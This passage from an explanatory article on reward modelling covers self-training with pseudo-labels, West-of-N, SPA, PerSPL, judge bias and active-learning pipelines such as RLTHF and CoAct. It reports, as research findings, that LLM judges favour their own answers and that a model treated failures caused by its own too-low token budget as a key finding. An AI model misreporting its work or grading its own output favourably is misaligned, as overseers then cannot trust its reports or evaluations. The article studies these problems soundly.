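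Edits also cover only the mistakes that somebody thought to create. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) make this argument about robots in *The Right Kind of Wrong*. Some projects create examples of failure by reversing videos of successful attempts, but robots fail in many other ways. The paper does not test reversed videos, but it compares reward models trained on four other kinds of failure, including a robot's own attempts, people deliberately failing at the task and simulated failures.

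All four kinds helped. Robots trained with the original reward model succeeded in 40 percent of trials on average, and those trained with the adapted models in 60 to 73 percent. In the cup-stacking task, the original model gave a score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything, because some cups were already stacked. Training with that reward reduced the robot's success rate from 45 to 5 percent.

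A language model can make mistakes that no editing rule produces, such as citing a real paper for a claim that isn't in the paper. If neither the labelled responses nor the edits include such a mistake, the team has to collect new responses from the current policy and decide whether people or a model should label them.

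## How to have a model label new pairs

The policy can write new responses to any number of prompts, and a reward model can label the resulting pairs using only some computing. These labels are only predictions of what people would choose, so a team has to decide which ones to trust. Most methods are forms of self-training, in which a model learns partly from its own predictions.

### The self-training loop

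He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, use a simple version of the loop, called SSRM:

1. Train a reward model on the human-labelled pairs.
2. Have it predict which response people would prefer in every unlabelled pair.
3. Keep the pairs where it gives its predicted winner a probability of at least s, and add them to the human-labelled pairs.
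4. Train the model further on the combined set and return to step 2.

The threshold s was 0.8 in their experiments. Each round starts with the human labels alone, and the model predicts labels for the whole pool again, so a pair that passed the threshold in one round can drop out in the next.

Leaving out the division by the number of pairs, the training loss is

−Σ over human-labelled pairs of ln P(human label) − Σ over unlabelled pairs of 1[c ≥ s] × ln P(predicted label)

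Here c is the probability that the previous round's model gave to its predicted winner, and 1[c ≥ s] equals 1 if c is at least the threshold s and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example with five unlabelled comparisons, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the two with predictions of 0.97 and 0.94 and ignores the rest. The ignored pairs are good candidates for human labels, and pipelines such as SURF and RLTHF also choose comparisons for people to judge.

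If the model is well calibrated, each pair above a confidence threshold of 0.8 has at most a 20 percent chance of a wrong label. A higher threshold gives more accurate labels but leaves fewer, easier pairs.

### Why labelling every pair adds little

If the team skips the threshold and uses the model's own probabilities as soft labels, training changes nothing. When the model gives response A a 70 percent chance of being preferred, for example, the target is also 70 percent, so the loss is already as low as it can be.

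SSRM uses hard labels, so if the model gives A a 70 percent chance of winning, the label records only that A won. Training on these labels makes the model more certain of each prediction, but a model that fits all of them makes the same choices as before. He and colleagues say this is why they need a threshold.

Hard labels can also do harm, because the least reliable ones have the most influence. As with human labels, each pair moves the scores in proportion to 1 − P. A pair predicted at 0.51 has a weight of 0.49 and one predicted at 0.97 has a weight of 0.03, so the first label has about sixteen times the influence of the second, although it is wrong almost half the time. A threshold on the prediction removes these near-random labels.

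Each remaining label has a small weight, so self-training needs many of them to make a difference. It can still help by changing predictions for other pairs. If the model learns from thousands of clear cases that people dislike code that crashes, it may become more confident about a case where the crash is harder to spot.

### West-of-N: the best and worst of 64 responses

Another way to get reliable pseudo-labels is to pair responses that differ a lot in quality. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson et al., 2024) samples N responses to each prompt from the policy, then pairs the one that a base preference model ranks best with the one it ranks worst. The paper also compares this method with using more human data, which makes it especially useful to anyone paying for labels.

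The main experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with 64,000 human-labelled pairs of summaries. Pace and colleagues trained the base model on half of the human data. They used the posts from the other half without their labels, and the policy generated 64 new summaries of each post. The policy and the reward model were both versions of T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters.

The base model reads two summaries together and predicts which one people would prefer. Comparing all 64 summaries with each other would take 2,016 comparisons per post, so the team ran a knockout tournament instead. The first round has 32 comparisons. The model then compares winners with winners, keeping the preferred summary each time, and losers with losers, keeping the less preferred one, until one summary is left in each group. This takes another 62 comparisons. The two remaining summaries make up the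 new pair.

The team then trained a new reward model on equal parts human-labelled and West-of-N pairs. This model scores each summary separately, as reinforcement learning requires. The table shows its accuracy on held-out human labels and on the high-confidence subset of those labels. For the last column, each reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, and a separate preference model compared that choice with one ordinary summary from the policy.

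| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy on high-confidence labels (%) | Win rate of the chosen summary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human data | 70.9 | 78.0 | 85.2 |
| The same, plus plain self-training on two responses per post | 70.2 | 76.6 | 85.0 |
| The same, plus the best of 64 paired with a random response | 69.5 | 76.1 | 87.0 |
| The same, plus West-of-N pairs | 72.5 | 79.7 | 90.4 |

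Plain self-training made the model slightly worse, while West-of-N raised its accuracy by 1.6 points. Pace and colleagues report the largest gain as about 2.3 percent, which is 1.6 points divided by 70.9. They compare this with the gain of about 1 percent that earlier research on the same kind of summaries found from doubling the human data. They also trained one policy with the West-of-N reward model and another with a reward model trained on all the human data. GPT-4 compared the two policies' summaries of 1,000 posts and preferred the West-of-N policy's more often.

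The comparison favours West-of-N in one respect, because only its reward model was trained with the help of a more accurate kind of model. The base model that chose the pairs was trained on the same half of the human data as the 70.9 percent model, but it took both summaries as input together and was already 72.5 percent accurate, the same as the final reward model. The reward model trained on all the human data had no such help. Some of the 1.6-point gain may therefore come from distilling the base model into the reward model. A fairer test would train the base model on all the human labels and then use its output to train a reward model.

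This cannot explain the whole result, since the choice of pairs matters too. Self-training hurt performance with two responses per post, but performance improved as N grew.

On the other datasets, the gains were smaller when the base model was less accurate, as on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where its accuracy was 66.9 percent. West-of-N also improved reward models trained only on AI labels. Using West-of-N with AI labels gave results similar to those from a base of human labels, although machine judges again measured the policies' quality.

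### Why this can match extra human labels

Pace and colleagues attribute the result to who wrote the summaries. Other models had written most of the summaries people compared, and the current policy was very unlikely to write them. More human labels on these old summaries make the reward model more accurate on text it will rarely have to score. West-of-N pairs come from the policy, so they improve the reward model on the kind of text it will score during training. Even with N = 64, the policy was orders of magnitude more likely to write the West-of-N responses than the ones in the human data.

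Repeating the procedure provided some of the best evidence for this account. After training the policy with the new reward model, the team sampled new responses and made new West-of-N pairs from them. Further rounds reduced the accuracy gain on the old human-labelled pairs but improved the summaries that the reward model chose from the policy's own samples. The third row of the table has a similar pattern, with lower accuracy than the base model but a higher win rate.

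New pairs need mostly correct labels as well as on-policy responses. Plain self-training also used the policy's own responses, but it improved neither accuracy nor the win rate. West-of-N pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to make correct labels more likely. Removing its least confident pairs improved the results further.

In the earlier summarisation research, by contrast, filtering human labels by confidence made the reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that the loss of data may explain this, and that close comparisons are informative when a person judges them. A model's label on a close comparison gives little information about people's preferences.

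The study does not show that a machine label is as useful as a human label on the same pair. The extra human labels were for old summaries, and nobody tested the same number of human labels on the policy's new summaries. If people label the current policy's responses, those labels might help more than the study suggests.

Generating the new pairs also takes computing power. If each of the 32,000 unlabelled pairs came from a different post, the policy had to write about two million summaries. Writing them is usually much cheaper than collecting 32,000 careful human judgments, but the cost grows with the size of the policy and the length of its responses.

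### What the accuracy theorem requires

Pace and colleagues prove that a West-of-N pair has the right label with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N goes to infinity. ε is the largest difference between the base model's predicted probability and the true one, over all possible pairs. If the model is never off by more than 0.05, the guaranteed probability of a right label is at least 90 percent in that limit.

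The proof takes three steps. Let M be the true probability for the pair on which people agree most.

1. The model gives that pair a probability of at least M − ε.
2. West-of-N chooses the pair with the highest predicted probability, so the chosen pair's prediction is also at least M − ε.
3. The true probability for the chosen pair can be lower than its prediction by at most ε, so it is at least M − 2ε.

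The theorem then sets M to 1, which gives 1 − 2ε but requires a pair on which practically everyone agrees. Such pairs exist among all possible texts, since anyone would prefer a good summary to random letters, but the procedure only uses the 64 responses that the policy wrote. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 99 percent agreement requires a score gap of 4.6, which may not occur among these responses if the policy consistently writes good ones. For condolence notes, the clearest pair might split people 70 to 30. With ε = 0.05, the guarantee is then 60 percent instead of 90.

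The other condition, that the error bound holds for every pair, is harder to meet. A low average error is not enough, because West-of-N picks the most extreme predictions, and these may include the model's worst mistakes. Suppose the base model gives its highest scores to responses that contain an invented statistic, and 1 percent of the policy's responses contain one. With two samples per prompt, about 2 percent of prompts have such a response. With 64 samples, 47 percent do, and each time West-of-N labels a response with an invented statistic as the best.

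This error would hardly affect the model's accuracy on randomly chosen pairs, but it makes the theorem useless. If the model predicts that 90 percent of people prefer the response with the invented statistic and only 10 percent do, ε is at least 0.8, so the guarantee is at most 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Even an ε of 0.25 would guarantee only 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

Test accuracy does not measure ε either. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, even a model with perfect probabilities would be only 70 percent accurate. A model with excellent accuracy could also be badly wrong about a rare kind of response.

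The experiments therefore support West-of-N better than the theorem does. Pace and colleagues recognised that a large N could exploit the base model's errors, but they found no decline in results up to N = 64. GPT-4 also agreed with the labels more often as N grew, although it would not detect errors that it shares with the base model.

### How far a small set of labels can go

He et al. tested SSRM on a mix of eight public datasets with about 700,000 pairs. They kept the labels for only part of the data and used the rest as the unlabelled pool. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

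| Model | Share of labels used | Those labels alone | After three rounds of SSRM | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 1/4 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1/16 | 68.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |

SSRM closed about three quarters of the gap to full labelling for Gemma and almost nine tenths for Llama. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. For Gemma, about 135,000 pairs passed the threshold in the first round, 231,000 in the second and 228,000 in the third. The Gemma reward model was underconfident at first but became better calibrated. A policy trained with DPO on its labels scored 2.29 on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades out of ten, compared with 1.76 for the policy trained on the original reward model's labels.

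The gain depends on how many labels a team starts with. He et al. used one sixteenth of the labels for Llama because a quarter left little room for improvement, so a team that already has plenty of labels should expect a smaller gain than the table suggests. The datasets include UltraFeedback, so some of the labels that SSRM made unnecessary came from GPT-4, not from people.

In *Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA), Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) apply self-training to DPO. They first used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 labelled UltraFeedback pairs, or 3.3 percent of the dataset. The model then generated two responses to each new prompt, labelled the one with the higher implicit reward as preferred, and trained on these labelled pairs. They ran three rounds of this, with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts.

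| Training | Share of labels used | Length-adjusted win rate | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | None | 7.6 | 4.7 | 6.34 |
| DPO on the small set | 3.3% | 9.0 | 7.7 | 6.81 |
| SPA | 3.3% | 15.4 | 21.1 | 6.94 |
| Zephyr-7b-β, with the full dataset | 100% | 11.8 | 10.0 | 6.87 |

The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2. SPA did better than Zephyr, which had the same base model and thirty times as many labels. However, as in the West-of-N study, the two models also differ in whose responses they learned from. Zephyr trained on stored responses from other models, while SPA used its own after the first stage, so we can't separate the effect of the response source from the value of the labels.

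SPA keeps every pair, even though plain self-training harmed the West-of-N reward model. It reduces the influence of doubtful labels instead of discarding them. For the 10 percent of pairs where the label looks least certain, the loss is

−[0.9 × ln P + 0.1 × ln(1 − P)]

where P is the model's probability for the assigned label. This loss is lowest at P = 0.9, so training stops pushing the model towards complete certainty. To find the doubtful pairs, SPA estimates what the model would predict if training had moved it further from its reference model. These corrections raised the length-adjusted win rate only from 14.4 to 15.4, so most of the gain came from the new pairs. SPA may tolerate noisy labels because a policy can learn from less precise data than a reward model can.

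The choice of reference model for the implicit reward mattered more. Starting from the model after the first round, Kim and colleagues compared four ways to label the next set of pairs. Measuring the reward relative to the model before any preference training gave a length-adjusted win rate of 15.1. Measuring it relative to the previous round's model gave 13.7, about the same as using PairRM as an outside judge (13.6). Using no reference model gave 12.8. The original model is probably the best reference because the difference from it reflects everything the policy has learned about preferences so far, including what it learned from the first 2,000 labels.

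SPA's 2,000 starting labels also came from GPT-4. People's labels may be less consistent, so the same number may not go as far.

### Labels for one person at a time

Later methods extend self-training to single responses. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) estimates a threshold from the labelled data and uses it to classify unpaired responses as good or bad. It applies the same threshold to everyone, so it cannot represent a person who prefers short notes in a group that mostly prefers long ones.

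*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate rule for each person. Users share a large pool of unlabelled responses, and each user has labelled a few pairs. A personalised reward model scores the responses, and a calibrator converts each user's scores into probabilities, using only that user's labelled pairs.

Suppose a user's preferred responses scored 2, 1 and 0.5, and the rejected ones scored 0.8, −1 and −2. The calibrator fits probabilities that never fall as the score rises. It assigns a probability of 0 to the two lowest scores and 1 to the two highest. The preferred response at 0.5 scored below the rejected one at 0.8, so the calibrator averages their labels, 1 and 0, and gives both a probability of 0.5. With a probability threshold of 0.8, an unlabelled response that scores 1.4 counts as liked and one that scores −1.5 as disliked. A response that scores 0.6 gets no label.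 The same response could get a different result with another user's labelled pairs.

This only works if scores are comparable across prompts, and ordinary reward-model training does not ensure this. Suppose the two responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, but the rejected response to the first prompt scores far above the preferred response to the second. PerSPL adds a small penalty on the square of each pair's average score, which pulls both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5.

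The penalty determines whether the pseudo-labels help or harm. The table shows accuracy for users whose labels were used in the main training. The HelpSteer2 users are simulated from human ratings, while the Reddit users are real.

| Dataset | Labels only | With pseudo-labels | With pseudo-labels and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, less varied users | 70.9 | 66.5 | 71.6 |
| HelpSteer2, more varied users | 65.4 | 62.5 | 66.0 |
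| Reddit, 100 labels per user | 69.5 | 63.7 | 70.7 |
| Reddit, 150 labels per user | 69.0 | 62.5 | 70.9 |

Without the penalty, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points. With it, they raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points over using the penalty alone. The penalty alone changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so its benefit came from making the pseudo-labels usable.

On Chatbot Arena, a dataset of real conversations, PerSPL reached 83.0 percent with 25 labelled pairs per user, compared with 81.3 percent for the best competing method. The test had only 38 users, and results varied by several points between runs. PerSPL also started from the internal representations of a strong Skywork reward model, which already reflected what people generally prefer, so it only had to learn from the 25 pairs how each user differs from other people.

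Pseudo-labels help less when the unlabelled responses come from models that didn't write the labelled ones. In a simulated test with 20 percent of the labels reversed, pseudo-labels added 3.2 points when the same models had written both sets of responses, but only 0.7 points when other models had written all the unlabelled ones. Teams usually face the second case when they use labels on old responses to judge a new policy's output.

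### How errors feed back

Unlike human annotators' mistakes, errors in pseudo-labels come from the model being trained. Suppose a reward model assigns an 85 percent probability that people prefer a confident answer with a false claim to a hesitant correct one. The pair passes a threshold of 0.8 with the wrong label. Training on this label raises the model's confidence in it and probably in similar wrong labels, some of which pass the threshold in the next round. Predicting every label again in each round does not solve the problem, because the new predictions come from a model trained on the old ones.

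A confidence threshold can strengthen a bias even when every label it keeps is right. Suppose that in 1,000 unlabelled pairs, the better response is longer in 600 and shorter in 400. A model that has learned to favour length will be confident more often when the better response is also the longer one. If it is confident in 500 of the 600 pairs and 100 of the 400, and is right every time, the longer response wins in 83 percent of the pairs it keeps, compared with 60 percent of the original pool. The next model, trained on those pairs, therefore learns to rely on length more.

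SPA's results are consistent with this. Between the second and third rounds, its win rate rose from 19.9 to 21.1, but its length-adjusted win rate fell from 16.2 to 15.4. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPA raised the ordinary win rate by 9.5 points over DPO on the small labelled set, but raised the length-adjusted rate by only 0.9. Most of the 9.5-point gain probably came from longer responses.

SSRM had mixed results on the same problem. The ordinary chat questions in RewardBench favour longer responses, while the difficult ones favour simpler responses, as He and colleagues note. Self-training raised Llama's accuracy on the difficult questions from 40.8 to 59.2 percent. But it lowered the accuracy of PairRM, an existing preference model, on these questions from 53.3 to 43.0 percent, which is worse than guessing. It also raised PairRM's accuracy on safety from 39.8 to 88.9 percent.

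The paper attributes the safety gain to new data that filled a gap in PairRM's original training. But the new pairs had no labels, so the preference labels must have come from PairRM itself. Self-training seems to have strengthened some useful knowledge that the model applied inconsistently, along with some of its biases. The average over all categories rose by 12 points, so it would not have revealed the decline on difficult questions.

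Keeping human labels in every round limits the damage from the model's labeling mistakes but does not remove it. He et al. warn that a model trained on too few labels can spread its early errors, and the confidence threshold does not filter out mistakes that the model makes confidently. Human labels correct a mistake only if they include similar cases.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A team can avoid some of these problems by having a separate language model label the pairs. Its mistakes are less likely to match the reward model's, but it has its own biases. One is self-preference, which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng define in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* as a model scoring its own text higher than other text that people consider equally good. They mention reward modelling as a use in which the same model may both write and judge the text.

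A judge may prefer its own answer because it is biased or because the answer is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) accounts for this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight language models answered medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight favoured their own answers, including the models whose answers the panel ranked lowest.

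More capable judges may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. Capable models can also overlook faults in their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test at the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a token budget, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models it was evaluating. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round of tests met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model that misses faults in its own answers would be a poor judge of them, although these tests did not involve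 preference labelling.

Self-preference matters most when the candidates come from different sources. If a judge labels answers from thirty models including itself, it will choose its own style too often, and DPO will train the policy towards that style. If all the candidates come from the policy being trained, as in West-of-N, the judge cannot favour one model's answers over another's, but it can still favour wording that resembles its own.

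The same bias can also hide the damage during evaluation, because a policy that has learned a judge's preferences will score well with that judge whether or not people like its responses. Pace and colleagues therefore used Google's PaLM 2 to produce the AI labels for one of their comparisons and GPT-4 to evaluate the results. Using two models protects against the bias of a single model but not against biases that both share, such as a preference for long answers.

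The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of the pairs that passed the threshold, without seeing the model's choice. If the model's average confidence is 90 percent and people agree with only 75 percent of 200 labels, the shortfall is about five standard errors, too large to be chance. The sample should include enough pairs of each important kind, because PairRM's results show that labels can be getting worse in one category even when the average is good.

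## How to use both in one pipeline

A team can split the unlabelled pairs by the model's confidence, with people judging the low-confidence pairs and the model labelling the high-confidence ones. Active learning and pseudo-labelling then rarely select the same pair. Their gains may still not add up, and few experiments have tested whether they do.

### How many errors the human labels correct

Suppose a reward model labels a pool of 10,000 pairs. It is right on 90 percent of the 4,000 pairs where it is most confident and on 60 percent of the other 6,000, so the confident group contains 400 wrong labels and the less confident group contains 2,400. The team can afford 1,000 human labels, and we assume for now that all of them are correct.

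| Where the human labels go | Machine errors they correct | Errors left in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure pairs | 400 | 2,400 |
| Random pairs | 280 | 2,520 |
| Confident pairs | 100 | 2,700 |

A random draw does fairly well because 600 of its 1,000 pairs come from the unsure group. Choosing only unsure pairs corrects 43 percent more errors, but this brings the accuracy of the whole pool to only 76.0 percent instead of 74.8 percent. The advantage also depends on the model being less accurate on the pairs it is unsure about. If the model were right on 72 percent of the pairs in both groups, 1,000 labels would correct 280 errors whichever pairs the team chose.

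Many pipelines discard the uncertain pairs that nobody has judged. The training set then has 5,000 pairs and is 92.0 percent correct with targeted labels, compared with 4,600 pairs and 92.2 percent with random labels. Targeting provides 1,000 correct labels on uncertain pairs instead of 600, but it doesn't make the training set more accurate overall.

Human mistakes change these figures. If people are right 80 percent of the time on all pairs, 1,000 labels on unsure pairs remove a net 200 errors, but 1,000 labels on confident pairs add a net 100, because the model was more accurate than people there. Labeling 1,000 random pairs removes a net 80. Targeting unsure pairs therefore matters more when people make mistakes, as long as most of those mistakes are not on the same pairs the model gets wrong. If people are right on only 65 percent of the unsure pairs, 1,000 labels on them remove a net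 50 errors.

The machine labels on the confident pairs contribute too. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CoAct*, prove a bound on how much they help. Let N_h be the number of correct human labels, N_m the number of machine labels and ε the share of machine labels that are wrong. A policy's shortfall is the difference between its expected reward and that of the best possible policy. Then

(shortfall with human labels only) / (shortfall with both) ≥ √(1 + N_m(1 − 2ε)² / N_h)

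Each machine label thus counts as (1 − 2ε)² of a human one, which is 0.64 for the confident pairs in the example and 0.04 for the unsure pairs. The 4,000 confident labels are worth 2,560 human labels, and adding them to the 1,000 real ones divides the shortfall by at least 1.9. Adding the machine's labels for the remaining 5,000 unsure pairs would raise the average error rate of the machine labels to 27 percent. All 9,000 would then be worth only 1,960 human labels, fewer than the confident 4,000 alone, which is another reason to use a confidence threshold.

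The bound assumes that machine errors are random, so it does not cover a systematic bias such as a preference for long answers. The formula also takes into account how many human labels there are but not which pairs they are for, so it supports mixing human and machine labels but not using active learning to choose which pairs humans label.

### SURF: queries, pseudo-labels and cropping

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, combined active learning with both kinds of augmentation to train simulated robots. Their procedure repeats five steps:

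1. The robot acts under its current policy, and the program stores recordings of what it does.
2. Three reward models predict which of two short recordings the teacher would prefer. The teacher labels the pairs on which their predictions disagree most.
3. The program draws ten times as many unlabelled pairs at random. It keeps a pseudo-label only if the predicted probability exceeds 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks.
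4. The program crops both recordings in a pair to the same shorter length, starting at random points, and keeps the label.
5. The reward models train on all these pairs, and the policy trains on the new rewards.

The two crops must be the same length because a recording's score is the sum of the rewards at each step, so a longer crop could score higher just by being longer. Copying the label assumes that the teacher would still prefer the same recording after cropping. That assumption could be wrong if the crop removes the moment that decided the comparison, such as a window opening.

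On a task called Window Open, SURF needed 400 labels to match a robot trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE, the method it builds on, needed 2,500. Park and colleagues took the PEBBLE figure from that method's own paper and did not repeat the run. When they gave both methods the same number of labels, SURF did better on all six manipulation tasks.

They also tested the two kinds of augmentation separately, using 100 labels to teach a simulated figure to walk. Pseudo-labels improved the results a lot, and cropping helped both with and without them. The advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 labels. Adding random noise to the robot's recorded states made the results worse.

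SURF and PEBBLE both chose their queries by disagreement, so the drop from 2,500 labels to 400 measures what augmentation adds to active learning. It doesn't show whether random queries would have done as well with the same augmentation. The labels came from a program that always preferred the recording with the higher true reward.

The strict thresholds may not suit language models. A probability of 0.99 requires a large score gap between the two items compared. Robot recordings can reach that gap because small differences add up over many steps, but two good answers to the same question may rarely reach it.

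### Spending expert labels on a labelling model

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, used a small budget to train a labelling model, which then labelled the policy's training data. The policy started as Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned on the better part of about 3,000 conversations, and wrote four responses to each of 16,800 prompts. GPT, in the role of the expert, explained and scored a selected few of these responses from 0 to 5. Another copy of Llama-2 learned to write such evaluations and scored the remaining responses. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a pair for DPO.

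About 1,700 expert scores were enough to train a model that labelled nine times as many pairs. With randomly chosen queries, the resulting policy gained more than one point on AlpacaEval 2 and on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Using the expert's scores without a labelling model gained less than 0.1 points.

The choice of queries made a smaller difference. Chen and colleagues compared random queries with two versions of k-center, which spreads queries over the space of texts. One version embedded each prompt with its response, and the other embedded only the prompt. The table shows the gain in points with 1,700 queries, and the spread over nine training runs.

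| Benchmark | Random | k-center, prompt and response | k-center, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 1.18 ± 0.57 | 1.24 ± 0.62 | 1.33 ± 0.56 |
| MMLU with five examples | 1.00 ± 0.25 | 1.38 ± 0.26 | 1.26 ± 0.55 |
| MMLU without examples | 0.10 ± 0.81 | −0.07 ± 1.58 | 0.54 ± 0.53 |

Most of the differences between rules are smaller than the spread. The team tested four budgets, from 400 to 4,800 queries, on the three benchmarks. The version with prompts and responses beat random selection in eight of the twelve comparisons, and the prompt-only version did so in seven. The advantage was most consistent on MMLU with five examples, which measures knowledge more than the qualities people usually judge in a response.

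Larger budgets did not always help either. With random queries, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 1.42 points at 1,200 queries to 0.86 at 4,800, even though the labelling model predicted the expert's scores more accurately as the budget grew. Chen and colleagues suspect that some label noise keeps the policy from fitting the labelling model too closely, but the fall is also within the spread, so it may be due to chance.

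The results also depended on whose responses the expert scored. The team had GPT score the 3,000 stored conversations, but so many scores were high that a training set with equal numbers of each score could use only 200 conversations. Trained on that set, the policy gained 0.84 points on AlpacaEval 2 and almost nothing on five-shot MMLU. The policy's own responses had more varied scores, so the team could use nearly all of the queries it paid for.

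K-center selects data without using the model's confidence, so this experiment does not test the division of labour in the invented example. The expert was also a language model, so all the labels were pseudo-labels.

### Sending likely machine errors to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, test the division of labour more directly. Their method has a language model label everything and then looks for the labels that are most likely to be wrong:

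1. GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
3. The program ranks the pairs by how far the reward model scores the labelled winner above the loser. A negative margin means that the reward model disagrees with a label it was trained on.
4. The program reverses the labels with the most negative margins, and people judge the pairs just above them in the ranking.
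5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the machine labels with large margins. The procedure then returns to step 3.

The ranking works because a reward model mainly learns the patterns that most of its labels share. If GPT-4o usually prefers correct answers but has labelled one wrong answer as better, the trained reward model will probably give that label a low margin. The program sets its cut-offs where the curve of ranked margins bends sharply. If the upper bend is at a margin of 3, for example, the program reverses labels with margins below −3 and sends people the pairs from −3 upwards.

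The team tested the method on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF) and on the TL;DR summaries. To save labels, they ran the loop on a quarter of each dataset and had the final reward model label the rest. The table shows how accurately the reward models predicted held-out labels when GPT-4o mini supplied the first labels.

| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0 | 74.7 |
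| Five rounds without human labels | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Five rounds with human labels, without repetition or the extra filtering | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Five rounds of the full method | 87.7 | 83.7 |

Each round used human labels for 4 percent of the quarter, so five rounds on HH-RLHF took about 8,000 labels, or 5 percent of the dataset. Without human labels, the loop could not correct its own mistakes. But the human labels barely helped until the team repeated them and left out more of the doubtful machine labels. A few thousand corrections probably have little influence on a reward model that also trains on many more wrong labels of the same kind.

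Starting from GPT-4o's labels, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as a random baseline on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. The baseline replaced GPT-4o's labels on random pairs with human ones, apparently without repeating the human labels or filtering the rest. Targeted labels also did little without those two steps, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from targeting.

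The team also trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their responses with those of the model before DPO. On HH-RLHF, the win rate was 49.2 percent with GPT-4o's labels alone, 52.5 percent with human labels added for randomly chosen pairs, 58.1 percent with RLTHF and 55.7 percent with human labels for every pair.

According to the paper's appendix, nobody judged any new pairs. The team trained a reward model on all the existing human labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with the model's predictions, which was 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in TL;DR. They used the altered labels as the correct answers in all the experiments because they believed the original labels contained many mistakes. There is some evidence for this, since DPO on the altered labels gave a win rate of 55.7 percent on HH-RLHF, compared with 51.0 percent on the originals.

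Even so, the experiment does not show that 6 percent of the usual human labour is enough. The team needed every original label to produce the answers it treated as correct. Those answers were also constructed to agree with a reward model, so another reward model can predict them more easily than it can predict real people's choices. New annotators would probably give labels like the original ones, a quarter of which count as wrong here. In the invented example, labels that are 75 percent right would remove 150 errors from the unsure group instead of 400, and RLTHF would train on each wrong label four times.

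### Mistakes the model makes with confidence

In the invented example, the 400 errors among the high-confidence pairs remain uncorrected if people review only the low-confidence ones. CoAct reserves part of the human budget for such errors. For each maths or science problem, the policy generates several solutions. CoAct treats a solution with the most common final answer as preferred and one with the least common answer as rejected. It measures the model's confidence by the share of solutions that reach the most common answer.

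People check the pairs with the lowest confidence. They also check some high-confidence pairs, chosen because their problems look unlike those where earlier checks found the model right. Xu and colleagues expect confident errors to be more common on unfamiliar problems. The remaining high-confidence pairs keep the model's labels. The model also writes new problems similar to the ones it has answered correctly, and labels its solutions in the same way.

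On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one of the two base models started at 23.5 percent accuracy. After four rounds it reached 34.6 percent with random queries, 39.4 percent with the best active rule that used no self-labelled pairs, and 43.6 percent with CoAct. On the harder MATH problems, CoAct trailed random queries after the first round, 8.5 percent to 11.4 percent. CoAct differs from the other active rules in its queries, its self-labelled pairs and its new problems, so its lead on GSM8K does not show how much each contributed. Counting final answers also requires problems with a definite answer, so it would not work for tasks such as writing condolence notes.

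In the Skywork pipeline, Liu and colleagues use human labels to find where the current reward model is wrong or unsure. For each such pair, they retrieve up to eight similar unverified pairs, and fewer when the model gives the correct label a higher probability. A pair predicted correctly with probability 0.7, for example, brings in three. Language models then label the retrieved pairs, guided by similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

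Adding the human-labelled examples to the prompt improved the reward model by 0.9 points more than plain machine annotation did, though direct human curation still helped more. This comparison used a random subset of the unverified pairs, so it measures the value of the examples but not the value of searching for pairs near the reward model's mistakes.

A team can also set an acceptable error rate first and then work out how many human labels it needs. *HyPAC* (2026) divides items among a fast language model, a slower reasoning model and people to minimize cost while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit. It assumes that people are the most accurate of the three, which may not be true when one hurried annotator judges a close comparison.

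If a detector caught every machine error, people would need to label only the items the machine got wrong, which are 28 percent of the pool in the invented example, but real detectors miss some. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model checks machine annotations and sends the suspicious ones to people. Adding a 10 percent buffer to the ideal human budget nearly closed the remaining gap in performance on four of six datasets and reduced it on the other two.

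The doubtful pairs can go to a stronger language model instead of people. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) does this while the policy is training and immediately uses the judgments to update the policy. Unlike active learning, it does not train the reward model on the new labels, though the paper suggests this as a next step. That could free people to label the comparisons on which the stronger model is also unreliable.

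### Correcting for the way people's pairs were chosen

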